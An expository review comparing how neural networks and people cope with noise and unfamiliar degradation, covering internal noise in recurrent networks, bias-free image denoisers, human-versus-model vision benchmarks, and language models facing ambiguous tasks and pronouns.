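Dropout is a standard method of preventing a network from depending too heavily on particular units. It switches off a random selection of units on each training trial. In this experiment it worked best when it switched off 80 per cent of the units. Adding random noise to the input helped less. Two other common methods, penalising strong connections and rewarding varied choices, didn't help at all.

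Internal noise thus gave the networks almost three-quarters of the possible gain from using all five cues, but they still chose correctly less often than a solver that counts cues as if all were equally reliable. Accuracy alone therefore can't show whether the networks took reliability into account. Findling and Wyart tested this separately by estimating how much each cue influenced the choice. In the noisy networks, more reliable cues had more influence. Cues at every position affected the choice, although early ones had somewhat more influence than they should have.

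Their explanation is that, during training, a noise-free network can choose an action when the cue first appears and hold that choice perfectly through the four repetitions, which add no information. It never has to learn to respond to later cues. In a noisy network, the memory of the first presentation deteriorates with every step, so the network does better if it keeps using the input. When the later cues are different instead of repeated, it has already learned to combine them.

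### Taking the noise away again

The networks trained with internal noise came to rely on it. Their accuracy on the cue sequences fell sharply when the experimenters switched the noise off after training, whereas accuracy rose when they switched off dropout or noise in the input. If internal noise had only led the networks to learn better connections, removing it should have raised accuracy too, because the noise also causes errors.

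One reason is how the networks represented reliability. Findling and Wyart measured how strongly each cue pushed the network's output towards one action or the other. The average push was almost the same for all cues, and only 6 per cent weaker for the least reliable cues than for the most reliable. But the push varied more than three times as much from trial to trial for the least reliable cues, so their effect was erratic, while the most reliable cues pushed the output in the same direction nearly every time. Without the noise, this difference in variability largely disappears.

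Another reason is that a recurrent network tends to settle into stable patterns of activity, one for each action. Without noise, a contrary cue may not be enough to move the network out of its current pattern. Noise makes it easier for the network to leave that pattern when the evidence changes.

Findling and Wyart also report that the main pattern of activity in the noisy networks followed the ideal observer's changing belief about the correct action. This is suggestive, but Kalburge and Lengyel's objection applies here too, because activity that follows a belief doesn't show that the network computes with probabilities. The measurements of influence and the removal of the noise are more informative about how the networks reached their choices.

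### When the better lever changes

A second set of experiments used a slot machine with two levers. In training, one lever paid off 95 per cent of the time and the other 5 per cent, and the better lever stayed the same throughout each game of 100 trials. The networks had to learn which lever was better in each new game. In the test, the better lever became the worse one halfway through a game of 50 trials.

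The networks with and without noise both played the training game as well as possible. After the swap, the noisy networks soon moved to the other lever, while the noise-free ones largely stayed with the lever that no longer gave rewards. The noise-free networks' activity reflected the change from rewards to penalties, but this had little effect on their next choice. Removing the noise from the noisy networks after training slowed their response to the swap.

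Moderate amounts of internal noise gave the best results, and too much was harmful. The best amount for the levers was about half of what Findling and Wyart used for the cue sequences. They consider the two values similar, but someone building a network for an unknown kind of uncertainty would not know in advance how much noise to add.

In a further test, the better lever changed every 25 trials and the rewards were also less reliable. The noisy networks again did much better. They also gave more weight to recent rewards than they did in a stable game with equally unreliable rewards, as people do when conditions keep changing. As a control for measuring the transfer gap, Findling and Wyart then trained both kinds of network on the changing game itself. The two kinds performed almost equally well, and removing the internal noise now improved the results.

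The noise-free networks could therefore play the changing game, but had failed it because their training had not required flexibility. Internal noise narrowed the transfer gap, but on a task the network had practised, it only hurt performance. Random recall from memory similarly hurts people's accuracy on ambiguous cases, but it might help them when circumstances change.

### Whether noise helps people too

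There is good evidence that people's inference is itself noisy. *Noise in Cognition* (Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments that separate this noise from errors in perceiving the stimulus or making the response. In one, people had to combine several tilted patches to decide which answer was correct, and they saw exactly the same trials more than once. If someone answers the same trial differently the second time, a fixed mistaken strategy can't be the cause. About two-thirds of the noise in people's behaviour came from random variation in the inference. Sanborn and colleagues propose that the brain uses this randomness to explore possible explanations, which would make it part of how people reason under uncertainty.

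Findling and Wyart looked for a benefit of noise in 198 people who played an online two-lever game whose payoffs drifted over time. They fitted a learning model to each person's choices to estimate the noise, or random error, in each update of the levers' values. People with the least noise earned less than people with a moderate amount, just as the networks did best with moderate noise. The learning model by itself predicted that any added noise would lower earnings.

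This is a weaker test than the ones on the networks. Nobody varied the noise in people's heads, and the noise was estimated from the same choices that determined the earnings, so some other difference between people could have affected both the estimates and the earnings. Findling and Wyart attribute about 30 per cent of the noise estimated with such models to consistent biases. The players had also experienced changing circumstances all their lives, whereas the networks had trained only on stable levers. The study did not give people the cue sequences, so there is no human score to compare with the 87.3 per cent.

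### A failure with a known cause

When a network fails at a new level of noise, experimenters can sometimes find the part responsible. Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019), in *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*, studied networks that remove grain from photographs. They added random grain to clean photographs and measured the noise level as the grain's standard deviation, on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. The networks worked well at the noise levels they had trained on, but performance dropped sharply at higher levels in all four designs they tried.

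The units in such networks add a constant to the weighted sum of their inputs. Engineers call this constant a bias, which has nothing to do with prejudice. For any particular photograph *y*, the output of the whole network can be written as

*f*(*y*) = *A* · *y* + *b*

where *A* stands for a weighted averaging of the pixels and *b* for the combined effect of all the constants. Both depend on which units the photograph activates. Within the training range, *b* was small and the averaging did nearly all the work. Beyond that range, *b* grew explosively, and the network removed much less noise than there was.

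Mohan and colleagues then trained the same designs without any constants. These networks did as well as the earlier versions over the training range, and they still worked at more than ten times the highest noise they had trained on. At that noise they performed as well as the best networks of the time, so the transfer gap had almost vanished.

If every pixel value given to a network without constants is multiplied by some positive number, the output is multiplied by the same number. Suppose such a network has trained on noise up to 10 and receives a photograph with noise of 90. Dividing every pixel by nine produces a very faint photograph with noise of 10, which is within the training range, and the network's output for the original is exactly nine times its output for the faint version. This doesn't guarantee a good result, because the network must still cope with unusually low contrast.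 Mohan and colleagues have shown that the constants prevented generalisation and that removing them allows it, but they say that they have not fully explained why the network copes so well with the low contrast.

They also worked out how quickly the output should get worse as noise increases. At each noise level, the network in effect keeps a number of independent features of the picture and discards the rest. That number falls roughly in proportion to 1/*σ*, where *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise. The squared error from the noise that gets through is proportional to *σ*² times the number of features, and so to *σ*. The typical error per pixel therefore grows only with the square root of *σ*, so multiplying *σ* by nine should roughly triple it.

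In *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser*, Markou (2026) trained a compact network without constants on noise levels up to 64 and tested it on levels up to 200. Markou reports that performance declined smoothly and attributes this to the absence of constants, but did not train a version with constants for comparison.

The typical error, converted from decibels, was about 0.9 per cent of the brightness range at a noise level of 5, 3.6 per cent at 65 and 10 per cent at 200. It grew fourfold between 5 and 65, close to the 3.6-fold growth predicted by Mohan and colleagues' relation. Between 65 and 200 it grew 2.8-fold, compared with a predicted 1.75-fold. Accuracy can therefore fall smoothly but still faster than the relation predicts. Part of the extra error may be unavoidable, because Markou cut off all pixel values outside the normal range, which destroys information when the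 noise is strong. Testing another network trained at 200 would show how much of the extra error was due to the training.

Networks without constants coped with new kinds of random grain, but they did no better than ordinary networks when Mohan and colleagues blurred the photographs by an unfamiliar amount. Multiplying the pixel values of a blurred photograph doesn't change how blurred it is, so the property that helps with grain doesn't help with blur.

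In Orhan and Ma's task with two groups of input units, doubling the number of spikes from every unit strengthens the evidence but doesn't change the object's position. A network without constants would wrongly double its estimate of that position. The networks that Orhan and Ma trained on tasks of this type developed large positive constants, which helped keep the output steady as the number of spikes changed.

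## People and vision models tested on the same degraded images

Nobody can calculate the accuracy ceiling for a set of photographs, but it can't be lower than the best score that any solver reaches on them. Researchers can therefore give people and networks the same photographs and compare their scores. If people still name most of the objects in noisy pictures, enough information remains to name them, and a network that fails there has lost accuracy it could have kept. The same argument applies to people when a network outscores them.

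### Objects seen for a fifth of a second

Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017) ran one of the first careful comparisons of this kind in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*. People saw a photograph for 200 milliseconds, then a burst of visual noise for another 200, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 categories, such as dog, bottle or oven. The networks process a picture in one pass from input to output, whereas signals in the brain also travel backwards. The researchers used the short glimpse and the noise to limit people to something like a single pass too.

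The networks had learned to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories, over a hundred of them breeds of dog, so the researchers mapped those categories onto the 16. For the noise experiment, they turned the photographs grey, cut the contrast to 30 per cent and added a random amount between −*w* and *w* to the brightness of each pixel, which ran from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

| Solver | No noise | Noise with *w* = 0.1 | Fall in points |
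|---|---|---|---|
| People (average of five) | 80.5% | 75.1% | 5.4 |
| VGG-16 | 89.9% | 44.0% | 45.9 |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7% | 34.0% | 47.7 |
| AlexNet | 70.0% | 19.3% | 50.7 |

VGG-16 was more accurate than people without the noise but less accurate with it. People scored 75.1 per cent with the noise, so the ceiling, meaning the highest achievable accuracy, was at least that high and can have fallen by at most 24.9 points. VGG-16's accuracy fell by 45.9 points, so at least 21 points of its fall were avoidable. This is brittle degradation in the strict sense, whatever the exact ceiling is.

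When the researchers lowered the contrast, however, VGG-16 held up about as well as people. At 1 per cent contrast it still got 17.5 per cent right, while people and the other two networks did no better than guessing (6.25 per cent).

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, the team (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) extended the work to twelve kinds of degradation and compared people's answers in 82,880 trials with those of GoogLeNet and two other networks, VGG-19 and ResNet-152. People and networks did about equally well on grey pictures and pictures with false colours. People were slightly better at low contrast and when the spatial waves that make up an image were altered in either of two ways. They were much better with noise, blur, rotation, pictures stripped of their coarse shapes, and three versions of a distortion called an eidolon, which disarranges the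 picture in small or large steps.

Only three to six people took part in each experiment, though most of them did well over a thousand trials. Their earlier experience with distorted images is also unknown. People see rain and snow all their lives, but they have almost certainly never seen eidolons. In the 2017 experiment, they still named 75.3 per cent of objects correctly at a medium eidolon strength, while the networks averaged 38.3 per cent. Geirhos and colleagues took this as a sign that human vision generalises beyond the distortions people have already seen.

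### Favourite answers and returning certainty

As the noise grew, the networks began to give the same answer to almost everything. At *w* = 0.35, AlexNet answered "bottle" for 92 per cent of pictures and GoogLeNet for 86 per cent, while VGG-16 answered "dog" for 62.5 per cent. The researchers measured this bias by the entropy of the answers,

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of answers that go to category *i*. A solver that uses all 16 categories equally often has an entropy of 4 bits, and one that always gives the same answer has an entropy of zero. With 92 per cent of its answers going to "bottle", AlexNet can't have exceeded 0.7 bits. People stayed close to 4 bits at every noise level.

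People still got 45.6 per cent right at *w* = 0.35, so the pictures held usable information. If they had held none, always answering "bottle" would have done no harm, because any answer would have been right one time in sixteen. AlexNet can't have scored more than 14 per cent at this level, even if it recognised every bottle and every answer other than "bottle" was correct. The categories the networks favoured also weren't the most common ones in the training set, so the networks were not using a sensible prior. In an explanation they did not test, Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the networks may treat noise as part of the object's texture, while people see it as a layer in front of the object.

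The 2018 study also measured another kind of entropy, which reflects how uncertain a network is about a single picture. A network assigns a probability to each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories, and the more evenly it spreads them, the less certain it is. As the pictures got worse, the networks at first became less certain. Under strong noise and strong eidolon distortions, however, all three became more certain again, and ResNet-152 also did so under strong blur. Their certainty would therefore have given less warning about some very degraded pictures than about moderately degraded ones.

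A biased network is hard to repair by making its answers more varied. Geirhos and colleagues tried this with ResNet-50, a network of related design. They drew its answers at random from its probabilities, and flattened those probabilities until the answers were as varied as people's. At *w* = 0.1, its accuracy dropped below 10 per cent, while people scored about 75 per cent.

### Networks that trained on degraded pictures

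The researchers trained ResNet-50 from scratch on degraded photographs to test whether the networks had failed because they hadn't been trained enough on such images. Networks trained on one kind of degradation were far more accurate than people on that kind. Human accuracy, though it declined only gently under noise, was therefore well below the best possible.

These specialists did poorly on most other kinds of degradation, even similar ones. Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, looks to people much like the uniform noise in the table, but a network trained on one of the two scored close to guessing on the other. Geirhos and colleagues also trained two networks on eight kinds of degradation each, leaving out uniform noise for one and salt-and-pepper noise for the other. Despite this more varied training, the networks got only 11 to 14 per cent right on the noise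 they had missed. A specialist trained on that noise got over 70 per cent right on the same pictures, so the transfer gap was at least 56 points.

The researchers concluded that training on degraded images might not be enough, since nobody can train a network on every possible distortion. They had no formal human scores for salt-and-pepper noise, but informal comparisons suggested that people handle it about as well as uniform noise.

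Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) got a more encouraging result with noise in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*. They further trained a ResNet-50 that already recognised clear photographs, adding Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to half of the training pictures. They tested it on ImageNet-C, a standard collection of images with 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, snow and blocky JPEG artefacts, each at five strengths.

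Noise training raised accuracy from 42.3 to 47.1 per cent on corruptions other than noise, none of which the network had trained on, and hardly changed accuracy on clean pictures. The benefit was modest. The original network scored 76.1 per cent on clean pictures, so it had lost 33.8 points to these corruptions, and noise training recovered about a seventh of that loss.

Making a classifier more tolerant of noise did little for its tolerance of other corruptions. Rusak and colleagues trained a second network to generate the noise that most confused the classifier, while the classifier learned to withstand it. The amount of Gaussian noise needed to make the classifier misname a typical picture was 39.0 in their units for the original network, 74.8 after ordinary noise training, and 136.7 after training against the second network. On corruptions other than noise, the gain over ordinary noise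 training was only 0.6 points.

Rusak and colleagues point out that the 2018 study used far stronger noise. The standard deviation of the noise was similar, at most 0.52 in the 2018 study and 0.5 in Rusak and colleagues' best version, but the 2018 study added the noise to pictures with 30 per cent contrast, which made it about three times as strong relative to the picture. The 2018 study also trained its networks from scratch, and its specialists saw no clean pictures. Any of these differences could explain why noise training generalised further in one study than in the other.

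Newer evidence suggests that strong noise is not the problem. In *Better Models Through Worse Images*, Parde, Zhao and Tong (2026) trained AlexNet and VGG-19 on blur, on two kinds of noise, or on snow, fog and rain. Blur training helped the most widely, improving recognition of both blurred and noisy pictures. Noise training helped a great deal with noise and a little with blur, and weather training helped least. Networks trained on milder noise gained much less than those trained on strong noise, and about as little as those trained on weather.

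Both findings could be right if the benefit grows with the strength of the noise up to a point and then shrinks. Rusak and colleagues found such a peak at a standard deviation of about 0.5. Parde and colleagues' conference abstract doesn't give the noise levels, so we can't tell whether their networks trained on noise above or below that level.

Parde and colleagues also tested 20 people for each type of degradation, using pictures that began extremely blurred or noisy and gradually cleared until the person recognised the object. All the networks trained on degraded pictures matched the human thresholds better than networks trained only on clear ones. In earlier experiments, however, human learners often gained more for noisy tests from practising on clear cases, though these adults had already spent decades looking at blurred and badly lit things.

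### Larger training sets

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested 52 models and 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures. People again saw each picture for 200 milliseconds. The best models had caught up with or passed people on most of the sets, but people still did better on sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred photographs, and pictures that gave one object the texture of another. Models and people tended to fail on different pictures, even where their scores were similar.

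The size of the training set mattered most. Standard designs trained on 14 million to 940 million pictures did better than a more powerful design trained on about one million. Learning from unlabelled pictures made little difference by itself. Adversarial training, which uses tiny, deliberately misleading changes to the pixels, made networks more vulnerable to random degradation. The more strongly a network had been trained this way, the worse it did.

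A larger training set may help a network learn more general features of objects, which survive many kinds of damage, but it may also help simply by including damaged images. Collections of hundreds of millions of pictures from the web include grainy, blurred and badly compressed ones, so a test that was an uncertainty shift for the networks of 2018 may not be one for later networks. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged this problem. They thought it unlikely that CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned pictures, had encountered eidolons in training, but likely that it had encountered more grey and low-contrast pictures than the older networks had.

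### Distortions invented to be new

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that ImageNet-C has lost its value as a test of unfamiliar conditions for this reason. They searched LAION-400M, a large public collection of web pictures, and easily found examples resembling its noise, blur, weather and digital corruptions. They then designed six distortions that should be rare even on the web, each at five strengths:

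- Mosaic replaces square tiles of the picture with other photographs of a similar colour.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture as short bent strokes.
- Glitched shifts pieces of the picture sideways and displaces the colours.
- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares.
- Geometric shapes covers the picture with circles, stars and squares.
- Stickers covers it with small patches of other photographs.

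Nineteen people classified the pictures into 16 categories, in a total of 11,400 trials. They had 2.5 seconds to view each picture, over ten times as long as in the earlier studies, and could earn bonuses for high scores. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five strengths. EVA-G had the highest overall score of the models Li and colleagues list, and GPT-4o was a general-purpose chat model of the time. The last column shows another model, ViT-H, after the researchers trained it on the six distortions.

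| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA-G | GPT-4o | ViT-H after training on the distortions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 48.8% | 42.8% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 53.6% | 45.4% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 70.8% | 65.1% | 96.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 97.2% | 80.1% | 97.8% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 54.2% | 89.8% |
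| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 36.5% | 67.4% |
| All six | 47.0% | 55.2% | 67.5% | 54.1% | 87.7% |

Li and colleagues describe a paradigm shift, from people outperforming models to the best models matching or outperforming the best people. The overall scores support this, but the size of the lead depends heavily on the choice of distortions. On mosaic, vertical lines and glitched pictures, EVA-G averages 57.7 per cent and the average person 55.1. On the other three distortions, EVA-G averages 77.2 per cent and the average person 38.8. People did better than every model on the strongest version of the vertical lines.

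Each participant saw only two of the distortions, so each human average comes from about six people. The 55.2 per cent for the best person combines the top scores of different people.

Li and colleagues judged how new their distortions were partly by how badly existing models did on them. Difficulty alone is weak evidence of novelty, because a distortion can also be hard if it destroys information. The last column largely answers this objection. Before its extra training, ViT-H scored 79.9 per cent on the mildest vertical lines and 19.4 on the strongest. After the training, it scored 90.0 on the strongest, so those images still held enough information for a score of at least 90 per cent. Missing information can therefore explain at most 10 of the 60.5 points that the model lost before the extra training, and the rest came from unfamiliarity.

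On the luminance checkerboard, by contrast, EVA-G scored 97.2 per cent without special training, almost the same as ViT-H scored with it. The transfer gap on this distortion had nearly closed for the best models, while people lost almost half of their accuracy.

When shapes or stickers hide most of the object, models may use the background. The stickers cover 66 per cent of the object at the mildest level and 92 per cent at the strongest. Li and colleagues suspect that models pick up subtle cues from what remains of the scene. A model might, for example, recognise a fish partly from the water. The water is legitimate evidence in a test with 16 possible answers, but relying on the background would mislead the model if the fish were lying on a kitchen table.

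Li and colleagues also suggest that some models benefit from learning to fill in hidden parts of pictures during training, but any such benefit can be narrow. The larger version of BEiT-v2, another model trained this way, got 43.8 per cent right with stickers, better than the best person, but only 11.8 per cent with geometric shapes, compared with 21.2 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-50.

### Partly covered objects

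In *Evaluating model-to-human alignment on image occlusion*, Tousi, Al-Tahan and colleagues (2025) hid parts of photographs behind circles, leaving between 7 and 100 per cent of the picture visible. Twenty-seven people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, and 24 models classified the same pictures. All the models did well when nothing was hidden.

When most of the picture was covered, vision-language models (here, networks trained on pictures paired with text) kept much of their accuracy and were more accurate than people. Accuracy fell steeply for most of the models trained on pictures alone. Many of these also began to overuse certain answers, as the 2017 networks had done under noise. These answers were often "clock" and "bottle", perhaps because the covering circles look like parts of those objects. The vision-language models made more sensible errors, such as mistaking a dog for a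 bear.

Tousi and colleagues suggest that language helps a model infer the hidden parts of an object, but their experiment can't separate this from the effect of more training data. One of the models that beat people had learned from pictures alone, though from more than 100 million of them, so learning from language evidently wasn't necessary for beating people. Evidently it wasn't sufficient for robustness either, because a ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues trained in 2021 with CLIP's method of matching pictures to text did very badly on altered pictures.

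Tousi and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the images only briefly may have lowered people's accuracy. With more time, a person can look from one visible fragment to the next and work out what they belong to.

### Unusual poses and viewing time

*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2025; first posted in 2024) showed how much time matters when objects are turned into unusual poses, such as a lawn mower tipped on its end. The objects were computer-generated and had no background. Solvers chose between two names for each object, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

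| Solver | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision-only networks (average) | 99.6% | 67.1% |

With unlimited time, people took about two seconds and were no less accurate when the objects were turned. The best achievable accuracy on the turned objects is therefore at least 98.9 per cent, and nearly all of the networks' 32.5-point fall was avoidable. Turning an object can hide a telling part, such as the face of a watch, but it adds no noise, so the networks' fall was due more to unfamiliar views than to weaker evidence.

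People who saw the pictures for 40 milliseconds did about as badly as the networks. Ollikka and colleagues conclude that recognising objects in odd poses takes extra processing, which the burst of noise after the picture interrupts. On this basis they also criticise the 2021 comparison, which gave people only 200 milliseconds and so may have underestimated human robustness. The same problem can arise when testing machines, as Quax and van Gerven's digit-reading network would have seemed much more brittle than it was if it had been given only a single look.

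The LAION-C results weaken this criticism, because the best models still did better overall when people had 2.5 seconds. Extra time seems to help a lot with rotated objects, but none of these studies measured how much it helps with noise or blur.

The researchers deliberately included poses that another network, EfficientNet, had misclassified, which put the tested networks at a disadvantage because networks tend to make similar mistakes. The five networks averaged 80.0 per cent on poses that EfficientNet had recognised and 54.2 per cent on those it had misclassified. People still scored well above the networks on the recognised poses, the fairer half of the pictures, where they were nearly perfect.

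General-purpose models varied widely. Gemini 1.5 Flash got 97.7 per cent of the turned objects right, practically the same as people with unlimited time, and GPT-4o got 84.8 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 62.5 per cent, and Claude 3 Opus got 45.8 per cent, which is worse than guessing. These models are now old, but Gemini's score shows that even then not all machines had this weakness. Ollikka and colleagues' experiment doesn't explain what made Gemini different.

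### Changes that look mild

Experimenters usually rank degradations from mild to severe by how the pictures look to people. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) found in *VLM-RobustBench* that this ranking poorly predicts how much the degradations harm models. They altered pictures in 49 ways, most of them at low, medium and high severity, and asked open vision-language models multiple-choice questions about the pictures. These models take a picture and a question and reply in words. On a set of questions called MMBench, severe darkening lowered the average accuracy of nine models by 1.6 points, while mild glass blur, which makes a picture look as if seen through textured glass, lowered it by 8.1 points.

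The severity levels of different alterations are not directly comparable, because the researchers set "low" and "high" separately for each. Severe darkening may remove almost nothing that the questions depend on, while mild glass blur may erase small print. As with Lohn's degradations, a different choice of scale would give different numbers. More surprisingly, mild glass blur did more harm than stronger glass blur, which differences between the scales can't explain. Stronger blur is unlikely to leave more information, so this reversal probably comes from the models.

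The largest losses, of up to 34 points, came from changes in resolution and from stretching the picture like rubber. Saxena and colleagues suspect this is because the models first cut a picture into small square patches. Distortions that rearrange details within and between patches may disrupt this step more than a change in brightness does. The researchers did not test this explanation by altering the models.

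Turning the pictures upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points and inverting the colours lowered them by 10.1, although neither change removes information. Some of these losses may not be real errors, because altering a picture can change the correct answer to a question about the colour of a car or which of two objects is higher. A model that describes the altered picture accurately is then marked wrong.

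Saxena and colleagues also tested the models without pictures. Removing the pictures lowered accuracy by an average of 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, a harder set of questions, so even badly damaged pictures could do little harm there. On average, the smallest Qwen model did slightly better on MMMU-Pro when the pictures were altered. A flat accuracy curve can therefore mean that a model copes well with degraded pictures, or that it wasn't using the pictures much.

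No people took the test, so it can't show whether mild glass blur would also have lowered their accuracy more than severe darkening. But the results show a problem with claiming that a model is robust up to a certain severity, since a milder-looking change of another kind may lower its accuracy more.

### Tests from late 2026

People still do better than vision models on some pictures whose parts are visible but hard to put together. *GestaltBench* (November 2026) reported that people averaged 66.4 per cent on 120 items that require a viewer to combine local cues in a picture into a larger whole. Three models then answered a form with 60 of these items, with the same questions and scoring as the two people who had taken it. The two people averaged 66.7 per cent, while Qwen3.7-Plus got 30.0, GLM-5V-Turbo 28.3 and GPT-5.5 18.3.

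Two people are a very small sample, although their average is close to that for the full set. GPT-5.5 is also no longer OpenAI's strongest model. The human lead varied widely between families of items. On one family, people scored 88.6 per cent and the best model 17.5, but on another the best model scored 88.2 and people 71.4. The models detected the hidden targets better when given more specific instructions about what to look for, so some of their failures came from not looking for the right thing.

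*Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026), published the same month, also examined whether models can tell when a picture is too poor to rely on. It asked models to predict what percentage of questions they would get right at different levels of blur, noise, covering, compression and resolution, and then tested them. Of 25 open models, 24 predicted that blur would lower their accuracy and 23 predicted the same for covered pictures. This is more encouraging than the 2018 finding that networks became more certain again under strong noise, although predicting accuracy over a hundred questions is different from being certain about one picture.

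For blurred pictures, 23 of the 25 models predicted too large a drop in their own accuracy, and 18 did for covered pictures. They often predicted an accuracy of zero, but their actual accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell only to the level of guessing. Part of this error may be a failure to account for correct guesses. For crowded scenes, all 27 open models tested predicted too small a drop as the number of objects to count increased, and 22 of them predicted nearly the same accuracy for 21 to 50 objects as for one to three.

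## Language models on ambiguous and harder problems

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn from far more text than anyone could read, and their developers mostly don't disclose what it contains. This weakens the basic experiment, as it does for vision models trained on web images. The training text must have included many vague questions, so testing the models on vague questions may not create an uncertainty shift.

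Experimenters can control only what a model learns last. They can fine-tune it, which means training a finished model further on a small set of chosen examples. They can also put solved examples in the prompt, the text the model receives with the question. A model can often learn a task from these examples even though its connection strengths don't change. In both cases, the experimenters don't know what the model learned earlier, just as they don't know what a human participant learned in childhood.

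### Working out which task is meant

In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (2022), Tamkin, Handa and colleagues varied how much the prompt revealed about the task. In their test, AmbiBench, a solver labels sentences such as "The researcher is in the museum" with X or Y. The right label might depend on whether the sentence is about a human or an animal, or on whether the place is indoors or outdoors. The test uses six such features, arranged in three pairs. The sentences are always clear, and only the rule for labelling them is in doubt.

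In the first experiment, the prompt contained one sentence labelled X and one labelled Y, and either feature in the pair could explain the labels. An informative instruction named the right feature, while an uninformative one replaced the feature's name with the words "category withheld". People received the same text as the models, and each person answered only one prompt, so nobody could learn from earlier ones.

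When they weren't told which feature determined the label, people and many of the models scored about 50 per cent, the same as guessing. But people got every answer right when the label depended on whether the sentence contained a negation. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that negation stands out to people. In effect, people had a prior about what a questioner is likely to mean. That prior would mislead them when the questioner meant the other feature in the pair, whether the sentence contained a proper noun.

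When the feature was named, people were perfect on five of the six tasks. Two large OpenAI models of the time that had been trained on human feedback about their answers, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, came close. Equally large models without that training did poorly, and so did smaller models with it.

In the second experiment, solvers had to find the rule from examples alone. They labelled up to 20 sentences in a row and saw the right label after each. If the two features vary independently, a solver who knows which two features are possible needs very few examples. The first labelled sentence leaves two candidate rules, and each later one has an even chance of ruling one out. After *n* sentences, both rules are still possible with probability (1/2)^(*n* − 1). Even then, the two rules agree about half of all new sentences, so the accuracy ceiling on the next sentence is

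1 − (1/2)^(*n* + 1)

This gives 75 per cent after one labelled sentence, 87.5 after two and 97 after four. Tamkin and colleagues compared solvers with a slightly lower benchmark, a "Bayesian oracle" that guesses until the examples determine the rule and always answers correctly after that.

All the models fell well short of the oracle, but text-davinci-002 did significantly better than people, who performed about as well as two much weaker models. The shortfall is partly due to the choice of benchmark, because the oracle knows that only two features are possible, whereas a person might also consider the sentence's length or first letter. Tamkin and colleagues warn against calling the best model superhuman, since participants may have grown tired or distracted over 20 sentences.

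The models are long out of date, but the final experiment is still informative because Tamkin and colleagues controlled the training. They fine-tuned davinci, a large model without human-feedback training, on 272 ambiguous prompts from four of the tasks and tested it on the other two. The fine-tuned model caught up with text-davinci-002 and seemed to surpass it over the first eight sentences. A control version, fine-tuned on similar prompts in which only one feature varied, didn't improve at all.

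People who trained on idealised cases, by contrast, did better on ambiguous tests. The two results are compatible because those people were learning one fixed pair of categories, while davinci had to learn how to work out which rule applied. When only one feature varies, any rule that fits the first examples keeps working, so the control version never had to compare two rules.

### Clear and ambiguous pronouns

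A solver may also need to recognise when the evidence doesn't settle the answer. *CORRECT-DETECT* (Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pronouns. In "Matthew told Joshua that he rewarded the client", most readers take "he" to mean Matthew. In "Ruth told the aunt that she baffled the granddaughter", "she" could be either Ruth or the aunt. The test had 962 clear sentences and 968 ambiguous ones.

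The researchers worded the question in several ways, and the table shows some of the results. GPT-4o and o3 were OpenAI models, and Llama 3.1 was an open model from Meta. The human answers came from an earlier study.

| Solver and prompt | Right person, clear sentences | Ambiguity flagged, ambiguous sentences |
|---|---|---|
| People | 76.8% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.1, plain question | 90.3% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3.1, told to reason step by step about ambiguity | 42.9% | 75.2% |
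| GPT-4o, plain question | 87.7% | 22.9% |
| GPT-4o, told it may answer "ambiguous" | 41.9% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4o, asked if "the ambiguity here" can be resolved | 5.2% | 99.6% |
| o3, told it may answer "ambiguous" | 41.6% | 73.2% |

Every prompt that made a model flag more of the ambiguous sentences also made it name the right person less often in the clear ones. No prompt brought a model up to the human level on both tasks. Shore and colleagues suspect this happens because training rewards confident guesses and gives no credit for expressing doubt, but they did not test that explanation.

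Any solver that can't perfectly tell ambiguous sentences from unambiguous ones must trade some accuracy on one kind for accuracy on the other. A prompt can change how much doubt it takes for the model to answer "ambiguous", just as instructions can change how readily a viewer reports a faint patch. The wording that produced 99.6 per cent presupposes that the sentence is ambiguous, and GPT-4o almost always answered accordingly. People received only one set of instructions, so the study can't show whether their scores would trade off in the same way.

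The scoring also favoured people. They answered on a five-point scale, from "definitely" one person through "probably" and "mostly ambiguous" to "definitely" the other. On clear sentences, "probably" with the right name counted as correct. On ambiguous ones, "probably" with either name counted as recognising the ambiguity. Someone who always answered "probably" with the likelier name would have scored 100 per cent on both kinds of sentence without distinguishing them. Under most of the prompts, the models could only give a name or say "ambiguous".

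If only "definitely" counts as right, people's accuracy on clear sentences falls from 76.8 to 50.9 per cent. GPT-4o's most balanced result, 41.9 and 83.4 per cent, is then not far from the human 50.9 and 78.5. This rule may be unfair to people, since many who said "probably" would have given the right name if limited to the models' two options. The size of the human advantage therefore depends heavily on how one scores "probably".

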